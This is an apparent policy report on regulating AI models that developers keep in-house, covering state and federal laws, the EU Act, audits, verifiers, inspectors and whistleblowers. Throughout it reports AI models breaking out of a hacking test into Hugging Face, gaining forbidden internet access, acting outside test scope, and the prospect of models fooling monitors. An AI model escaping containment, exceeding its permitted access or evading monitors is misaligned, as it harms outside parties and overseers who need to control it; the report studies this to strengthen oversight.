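The statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law's high casualty and damage thresholds rule out most incidents. Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm. The model must deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic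 risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the models were taking a hacking test when they broke out. Under the same definition, a developer might not have to report a model that copied its weights to a stranger's server.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A less drastic remedy would be to change the definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so the law collects evidence for later policy. The report urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The present definition fails that standard because it left out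 one of the most informative incidents of the year.

A better definition wouldn't prevent late reports, because the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, so it could have gone unreported for seven months.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions on internal use. Large developers must send quarterly confidential summaries, and their frameworks must cover the same decisions about "extensive" internal use. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and officials may pass the reports to other government bodies, including the state's Attorney General.

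New York also requires large developers to register. They must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and must renew it every two years. California has no register, so its officials must work out which companies the law covers. Registration partly solves the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which officials need facts before they can demand them, because it gives New York a list of companies. The list doesn't show which models those companies run in-house.

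Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the bill with the other laws. Like New York, Illinois sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, requires large developers to keep current filings on their ownership and business details, and can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. According to the same comparison, all three state laws generally require actual harm before an incident counts, so the faster deadlines in New York and Illinois probably wouldn't have produced a report on Hugging Face either.

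### The EU: does in-house use count?

Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering most in-house use through its recital on models built into systems. The recital would apply this widely because a company that uses a model for real work normally connects it to tools, code and data, which turns the model into an AI system. Their argument comes partly from a paper by Pistillo, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

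Two exemptions might rule out this reading. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system is marketed or put into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption covers only the work leading up to use, so the Act still applies to the use itself. The Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers systems such as a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, but not a company's use of AI to speed up work on its commercial products.

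Their reading is plausible but has two weak points. It depends heavily on a recital, which can help courts interpret an EU law but doesn't create duties itself. It also concerns systems put into service in the EU, so it may not cover a model that staff use only in California, even if the company sells other models in Europe.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet the Act's requirements. Signatories must assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. These incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the company never releases the model. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face therefore looks much more likely to be reportable in the EU than in California, provided the Act covers the model.

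The Code's most useful document on internal use is the model report, which must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is close to what an official worried about automated AI research would want to know. The report is due when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models kept in-house, the EU mostly receives the company's safety framework, which describes its processes at a high level. This fits awkwardly with their own argument, because if in-house use counts as placing a model on the market, the model report should be due too. A ruling on this question would determine whether European officials learn what an unreleased model does or only what its developer's policy is.

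### Voluntary testing before release

The federal government has focused on access to models. In April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the White House considered requiring a review before companies could release the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, describing an order under which models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

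The June executive order was much milder. It set up a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to certain models before public release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* (2026) reports that the order came out two days before a House discussion draft of 4 June. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

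Testing a model can tell officials more than reading a company's summary of its own tests. But the order applies only to models headed for public release, so it doesn't cover those a company plans to keep in-house. A House bill announced in August, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would extend the testing arrangements to some internal activity. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-assisted development, including estimates of how much work models complete without human review. Companies could still decline to take part.

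### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July 2026. In September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

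The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

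The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows a good deal from California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it would have large developers send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, but to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill improves on SB 53 in several ways. A company could report on a different schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed. The Under Secretary would have to review every report, including the quarterly summaries, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Large developers would also have to register each year, and could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration.

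The duty to report incidents is also much stronger. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights would count even if nobody was injured. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have qualified. OpenAI linked its models to it on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 23 July. A regulator might also have argued that a duty to report arose in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw signs of forbidden internet access.

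The bill is weaker than California's SB 53 in one respect. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general, whereas the bill's prohibition covers only the public transparency report that accompanies a release. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the person lied knowingly and wilfully, which is difficult when the document is a summary full of judgement calls.

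The July text would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

| Rule | Regular report on internal use | Incident deadline | Recipient | What happens to the reports |
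|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services | Review of incident reports is compulsory; summaries stay confidential |
| RAISE Act | Summary every three months | 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Officials may share them with other government bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | None on a fixed schedule; a model report when the company places the model on the market | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | Officials can request further documents |
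| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary accepts | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Review of all developers' reports is compulsory; states can opt in to receive them |

### When does internal use become "extensive"?

Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer should review a model's risks before using it "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines that word. Kwon and Casper write that it could refer to how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how closely the company has connected it to other systems, or how much people rely on its output.

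How a company measures extensive use can decide whether the review comes in time. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and gives it to 30 researchers. In February they connect it to the code that trains the next model and leave it working overnight. In March the company gives the model to all 3,000 employees, who mostly use it to draft emails. Use became extensive in February if measured by influence on the next model, but only in March if measured by headcount. Because the company writes the framework, it can choose headcount, in which case it will review the risks after the model has spent a month on the company's most sensitive work.

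The quarterly summaries don't depend on this word, since they cover any assessment of risk from internal use. But a company can only summarise assessments it has made, and it decides how early and how often to make them, although it has to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use and follow that description.

The FRONTIER Act drops the word and refers to the decision whether to use a model internally. This is an improvement, though Kwon and Casper point out that a company may never make such a decision. A model can pass from experiments to everyday reliance without anyone choosing a date. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks would provide a firmer test. The law could require a company to finish its review before a model first does one of those tasks, such as changing training code or generating training data, however few people are using it. An inspector could check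 the date against the company's logs.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. The statute lists only three terms for review, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so the Legislature would have to reconsider the word "extensively" on its own initiative.

### Many small changes

The second problem is that both state laws let each developer set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. In February, staff train it further every day, connect it to new tools and give it a larger part in their work. By March it may be substantially more capable, but none of the changes required a new disclosure because each was minor by the company's criteria.

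Suppose that in January the model completes 30% of a set of difficult research tasks without help, and that the company treats a rise of more than five percentage points as material. If each week's changes add four points, the model completes 62% of the tasks after eight weeks, more than double the January figure, but no single week's rise counts as material.

The company is making the wrong comparison. If it compared each new version with the last one it had reported, the model would trigger the test in the second week, when it reached 38%. A regulator could require this comparison without deciding how large a change must be to count, and the company would keep its five-point threshold.

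Capability scores don't account for the permissions a company gives a model. In February the company might also let the model read internal documents, then browse the internet, then start other models. Each permission might look harmless to the person who approves it, but together they would let the model find a secret and send it outside the company. A company would have to review the whole set of permissions each time it added one.

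SB 53 has a larger gap for models that stay in-house than the example suggests. A company's criteria for a "substantially modified" model determine when it must publish a new transparency report, but only if it makes the model available to outsiders. If it never does, no change to the model, however large, requires disclosure before the next quarterly summary. Three months is a long time at the current pace. OpenAI increased the share of computing power it devoted to writing internal code a hundredfold in six months, the period covered by two summaries.

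The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write the criteria for substantial modifications. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", and deployment as making a model available to a third party. Read literally, the criteria wouldn't apply to changes in how a company uses a model internally. The drafters could fix this by adding a few words on internal use.

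The EU's Code deals with the problem more directly by tying reassessment to events such as giving a model more tools or more computing power to run on. It also requires an updated model report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined the company's earlier safety justification. The company still makes that judgement. Kwon and Casper expect that some companies will treat each change as immaterial, and regulators would have no independent monitoring to contradict them.

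### What companies could disclose instead

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that would give the quarterly summaries some definite content. It covers any model doing privileged work.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; where they are well ahead, such as in hacking; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of in-house computing they use |
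| Usage | The tasks they do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and controls; attempts to fool the monitors; results of tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how often it revises its rules |

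Charnock and colleagues identify four disclosures that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden. Companies would explain which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safety measures apply to internal models, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last is probably the most valuable because officials can compare the figure from one quarter to the next. They would also need the accompanying description of methods, since a company could reach 100% by having an engineer approve every change without properly examining it.

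The list of questions omits recent incidents, though Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere that disclosing them would help outsiders judge how often risks materialise. After the summer of 2026, incidents belong near the top of the list. A quarterly account of escapes, unauthorised access and similar failures would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in that don't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident.

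Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a standalone report to a section in the document that accompanies a new model, because much internal work isn't tied to a release. To define a significant change, they point to a proposal by Delaney and co-authors that a company should update its report whenever something invalidates its last published safety case. A safety case is the company's argument that the model is safe to use as planned. Updating on this basis would help with gradual change, because the comparison is with the whole earlier argument. In quarters without much change, companies would need to submit only a short confirmation.

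Developers object that disclosures could reveal trade secrets. For example, if a developer disclosed that an internal model came from an entirely new training run, competitors would learn about a product months early. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details to regulators or auditors first and publishing them after a short delay, with computing figures given as broad trends. They also note how much companies already disclose voluntarily. Anthropic has reported a fourfold average productivity gain among staff using Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has said its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex.

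On security, they argue that companies can publish descriptions of how they train a model to behave well, because these usually reveal no particular weakness. Details of how a company's monitors work might help a thief, or a misaligned model that reads them, to avoid the monitors, so those should go to trusted outsiders through the secure channels that auditors already use. This division is sensible, although it makes the regulator's own files a target for theft.

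Disclosure could also intensify the race between companies. If one developer reported that it had suddenly shifted computing power towards automated research, its competitors might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures in confidential reports or share them with third parties under non-disclosure agreements. The public would then depend on officials to notice the shift and respond.

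Confidentiality rules are least able to address companies' worry about reputation. They protect a company from bad headlines, but a regulator may still dislike what it reads. A company might therefore examine its own practices less closely so that it has less to disclose. This risk is especially high under SB 53, because the law requires companies to summarize only the assessments they have done.

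Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate what their reports would cost, though they expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models. They also accept that a developer could understate its risks and that outsiders would struggle to prove it. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because SB 53 already requires companies to publish their frameworks, and outsiders can later hold a published promise against a company. This deters companies only if someone outside eventually obtains the facts to compare with the promise.

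## What outsiders can learn through audits, whistleblowers and physical signs

### The jurisdiction circle

Regulators usually first establish that a law covers a company, then demand information from it, check that information against the rules and penalise any breach. For models that a company uses only in-house, this creates the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because officials can't demand the facts that would show the law applies until they have shown that it does.

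The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials couldn't send a request to a company they didn't know the bill covered. Kwon and Casper note that a developer could run a powerful private model for years in breach of the bill, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

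Registers such as New York's require developers to identify themselves, but regulators most need to find the companies that don't register. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, sets the fine for operating without registration at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for developers that have each spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which would hurt a company more, but only after someone had noticed that the company was operating.

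Everybody knows that OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, so this part of the problem is mostly theoretical for them. Officials lack knowledge of their particular models, and neither a register nor a quarterly summary written by the company provides that knowledge independently.

### Chips, power and cloud records

A regulator can get some useful facts from other businesses without having any authority over AI developers. Chip makers know who buys their chips, power companies know how much electricity a site uses, and cloud providers know who rents their machines and for how long. Anyone can buy satellite images of a data centre under construction.

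A rough calculation shows how visible a large training run is. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 such chips busy for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes, and the local power company would notice. A newer chip that did five times the work for twice the power would reduce the site to about 6,000 chips and 16 megawatts, so a run of a given size gets easier to hide as hardware improves.

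A power company can measure how much electricity a site uses, but it wouldn't know what the chips were doing. A site drawing 40 megawatts might be training a frontier model, answering chatbot questions, or both. Cloud providers can tell somewhat more, because a big training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, but they can't normally see what the resulting model can do.

Physical signs would also not have revealed a major recent change inside an AI company. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused this. Most of the speed-up came from AI models helping with the research, so someone tracking only the size of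 Anthropic's training runs would have had no reason to suspect it.

Kwon and Casper mention a measure that might do better, a limit on the total computing power a company can use to run a model before meeting its safety duties. This limit would catch heavy use of a finished model and would be harder to game than a rule about purposes. Somebody would have to meter that use, though, and a company that runs its own data centre also keeps the records.

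A developer could try to hide a project by splitting the work between sites, renting machines through subsidiaries or generating its own electricity. Companies that design their own chips also leave fewer records with outside sellers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes Anthropic's in-house chip team. A factory still has to make those chips, so some records would remain, but fewer businesses would hold them.

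Physical signs matter most for undeclared projects in other countries, where a regulator has no right to enter a building and staff may risk prison by talking. Customs records, power use and satellite images may be the only evidence. They can show that someone has built a very large computing site, but a frontier training centre, an ordinary cloud campus and a cryptocurrency mine can look much alike from above. Smuggled chips don't appear in customs records. Intelligence agencies may know more, but a legislature can't easily base a public rule on what they know.

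### Examiners the company invites

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the Berkeley group relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they let it use their models for free. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and said it expected the company to revise the public version as a result.

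Two later reviews show how much outsiders' conclusions depend on access. The first, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published in October and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right for the models Anthropic had in July, mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will stop being reassuring as models improve. METR gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

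Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The public still can't check all of the reasoning, because Anthropic left some of the internal report's examples out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

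In the second review, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff about how much AI was speeding up AI research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, including three code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier pace, with a wider range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

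In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that if you look only at public models, you can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal models rule that out.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Staff using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR got this figure from interviews and informal Slack polls. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding and had changed its mind several times as more information arrived.

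METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had also turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. METR says much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different view.

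Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might hand other developers "a roadmap". This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't explain why a government office with secure files shouldn't see them. No law required Anthropic to show them to such an office.

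In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) shows that the public and private versions of the company's report differed on this point. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but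 it led readers to think there was a margin that the private figures barely supported.

Outside examination also makes companies check their own conduct more carefully. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed Anthropic's January break-in, and the company found it only while assembling records to share with METR.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board.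 Nothing suggests that such ties softened METR's findings about Anthropic, which were awkward for the company shortly before its stock market listing. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic decides how much METR sees and can end the arrangement at any time.

A government body that runs its own tests on a model has the logs and doesn't have to ask for them. The UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests on Claude Mythos 5 and reported on 4 August that the model had acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, alongside a further report by the institute. The institute had helped cause the harm by deliberately giving the model internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. Its tests also can't show what Anthropic's own staff do with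 the model.

### Licensed verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would replace invitations with legal duties, requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Such an audit can only find departures from the framework. Calvin's list includes the claim that Anthropic has written an alternative "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. An auditor using that framework would have nothing to report about internal use, even if it went badly.

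The second, more demanding duty would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, and the bill expressly includes risks from internal use in that assessment. The verifier could request unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and would have to report at least every six months, describing any limits on its access.

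The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first, as Anthropic did with METR's report. The company could black out parts of the public version, but the Under Secretary could decide whether the company had removed too much, and federal officials could read the original on request. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

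On paper, a verifier could establish far more about an unreleased model than METR can, but the developer chooses and pays it. The spending threshold leaves a handful of possible clients, so losing one might cost a verifier a large part of its income. The Under Secretary may license only bodies that have shown their independence from the AI industry, but all of their clients for this work would be in that industry. The bill forbids developers from making an annual auditor's fee depend on the result. It has no such ban for verifiers, and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary has yet to write.

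Under other provisions, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That would give verifiers a strong reason to record problems. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt any verifier. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent.

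The bill could remove much of the conflict by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from fees charged to developers, like the registration fees already in the bill. Developers would probably object to having no say over who sees their secrets, but letting them challenge a particular verifier would address most of that objection.

Verification would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once the first suitable licence was issued, developers would have a year to hire a licensed verifier. If the bill became law early in 2027 and everyone met their deadlines, the first compulsory assessment might not begin until the second half of 2028.

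### Resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's on-site inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper note, so they don't have to wait for a report every six months. Bank supervisors likewise place examiners inside the largest banks. Someone who is there every day learns what normal work looks like, so departures from it stand out. Incident reports can't provide this knowledge because they describe only failures.

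A resident inspector at an AI company could watch a model gain permissions week by week, or ask why a training run had stopped. The inspector would catch gradual changes that developers may never report, and would also be useful when a company uses a model heavily before releasing it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing bank supervision as a precedent. The evaluators would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff are to have this access. Amodei is right that presence matters, but bank examiners also have state authority. A bank can't remove them, and their agencies can order it to change its conduct. Gyges points out that METR's authority lasts only as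 long as Anthropic allows it.

Resident inspection can fail even when inspectors have the full authority of the state. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them fast enough. Inspectors who work alongside the people they inspect may also come to see things their way, which is a reason to rotate them. A company could also avoid inspection by putting its most sensitive project in a building with no inspector or giving it to a contractor.

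The volume of records is a harder problem. In Anthropic's widest search for incidents, an automated first pass left 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Claude read those. No team of inspectors could read that many by hand. If they used the company's own model to search its logs, they would be trusting the system they were inspecting. A regulator would need its own tools and staff who could interpret the results. It would also have to stay within constitutional limits on searching private premises.

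### Whistleblowers

An employee can report something that no examiner thought to ask about. Staff know which models exist, which warnings managers overruled and which tests the company quietly dropped. Axios learned from employees about staff fears over unreleased models.

The law protects few of the people in a position to blow the whistle. California's SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer who maintains the training cluster and discovers a problem probably falls outside that definition. The statute protects disclosures only to certain recipients, such as the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and managers with power to investigate, and not to journalists or outside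 evaluators. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It would do little for someone at a Californian company whose work never touched Europe. US securities law separately protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on investors. This now matters at Anthropic, where a knowingly false statement to shareholders about a model's risks might count as such fraud.

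On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the last of whom had co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

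Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a policy that was too strict for the work they had to do. Meanwhile, anyone at OpenAI who answers an evaluator's questions now has a reason to check with a lawyer first, and METR and similar groups depend on people who answer freely. SB 53 might not have helped the three researchers even if it covered their jobs, because METR isn't one of the recipients it lists.

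David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi) reports his public statement that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that culture matters as well as rules and laws. Robinson was unusually well placed to judge, but such a general statement doesn't give a regulator a fact about a particular model that it could act on.

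A company can limit what whistleblowers know by splitting secret work among small teams. Kwon and Casper add that, to report a problem, insiders have to recognise it, see why a regulator would care, and accept the risk to their careers regardless of legal protections. There may also be fewer witnesses as models take over research, because fewer people will see each project from start to finish.

### What each source can establish about an unreleased model

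The table ranks the sources by how much they could establish about a model at a company that regulators already know about.

| Source | Does the model exist? | What can it do? | How does the company use and protect it? | Easiest way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector with legal powers | Yes | Yes, given independent tools | Yes, day by day | Move the work elsewhere |
| Licensed verifier | Yes, if records are complete | Yes | Largely, at least every six months | Hire a compliant verifier |
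| Invited examiner | Only if the company says so | Yes, for the models it is shown | Partly | Refuse data, redact or end access |
| Whistleblower | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes in great detail | Divide up the work; threaten jobs |
| Chips, power and cloud records | Only that a large project exists | No | No | Split the work or disguise the buyer |

The first two don't yet exist for AI in US federal law, so in practice officials depend on invited examiners such as METR and on employees. An invited examiner gets better data about the models it is shown, but an employee is far more likely to reveal a model that the company has decided not to show anyone.

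For an undeclared project, the order almost reverses, because no inspector or verifier will be there and physical signs may be the only reason anyone starts looking. Those signs are weak evidence about a model but good evidence about a site, so a law could require the operator of any computing site above a certain power draw to state whether it has trained a model over the legal threshold, with a heavy penalty for lying. A regulator can measure a site's power draw from outside, so it would know when it could require this statement.

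## The dispute over regulating before harm has been observed

Inspectors, verifiers and whistleblowers could tell a legislature a good deal about an unreleased model, but most of it would concern harms that haven't happened yet. Opponents of early restrictions think a government needs better evidence before it limits research. Supporters answer that better evidence may come too late to be useful. Both sides often treat all speculative evidence alike, although some kinds are much stronger than others.

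### Grades of speculative evidence

Evidence is speculative when it gives reason to expect a harm that nobody has yet observed. One way to grade it is by how much a person must assume to get from the known facts to the harm. The table lists kinds of speculative evidence roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | AI example | What one still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Observed near-miss | OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July 2026 | A similar failure will one day hit a weaker target or do more damage |
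| Measured capability | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws | Somebody, or the model itself, will use the skill to attack |
| Extrapolated trend | Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as a year earlier, by METR's estimate | The trend will continue, and dangerous skills will come with it |
| Expert forecast | Specialists estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | The forecasters have good judgement on a question where nobody can check it |
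| Insider testimony | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their strongest models were hard to control | The witnesses are honest, well placed and typical |
| Theoretical argument | A company could use secret AI labour to take political power | Every step of the reasoning holds |

A near-miss ranks first as evidence because the dangerous event happened, even though it didn't cause serious damage. Repeated near-misses are stronger evidence. The containment failures that LawAI listed in August 2026 came from four organisations, so one careless company can't account for them all.

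Measured capability is nearly as good a basis for regulation as observed harm, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, points out that a company could probably have released a model as skilled as Claude Mythos Preview without warning and without breaking any law, though the release might have caused significant harm.

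Trends in the inputs to AI are more reliable than trends in particular abilities. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, gives an estimate that GPT-4's training used more than 66 times as much computing as GPT-3's, in line with more than a decade of growth. But models did no better than chance on a test of three-digit arithmetic until they became much better without warning.

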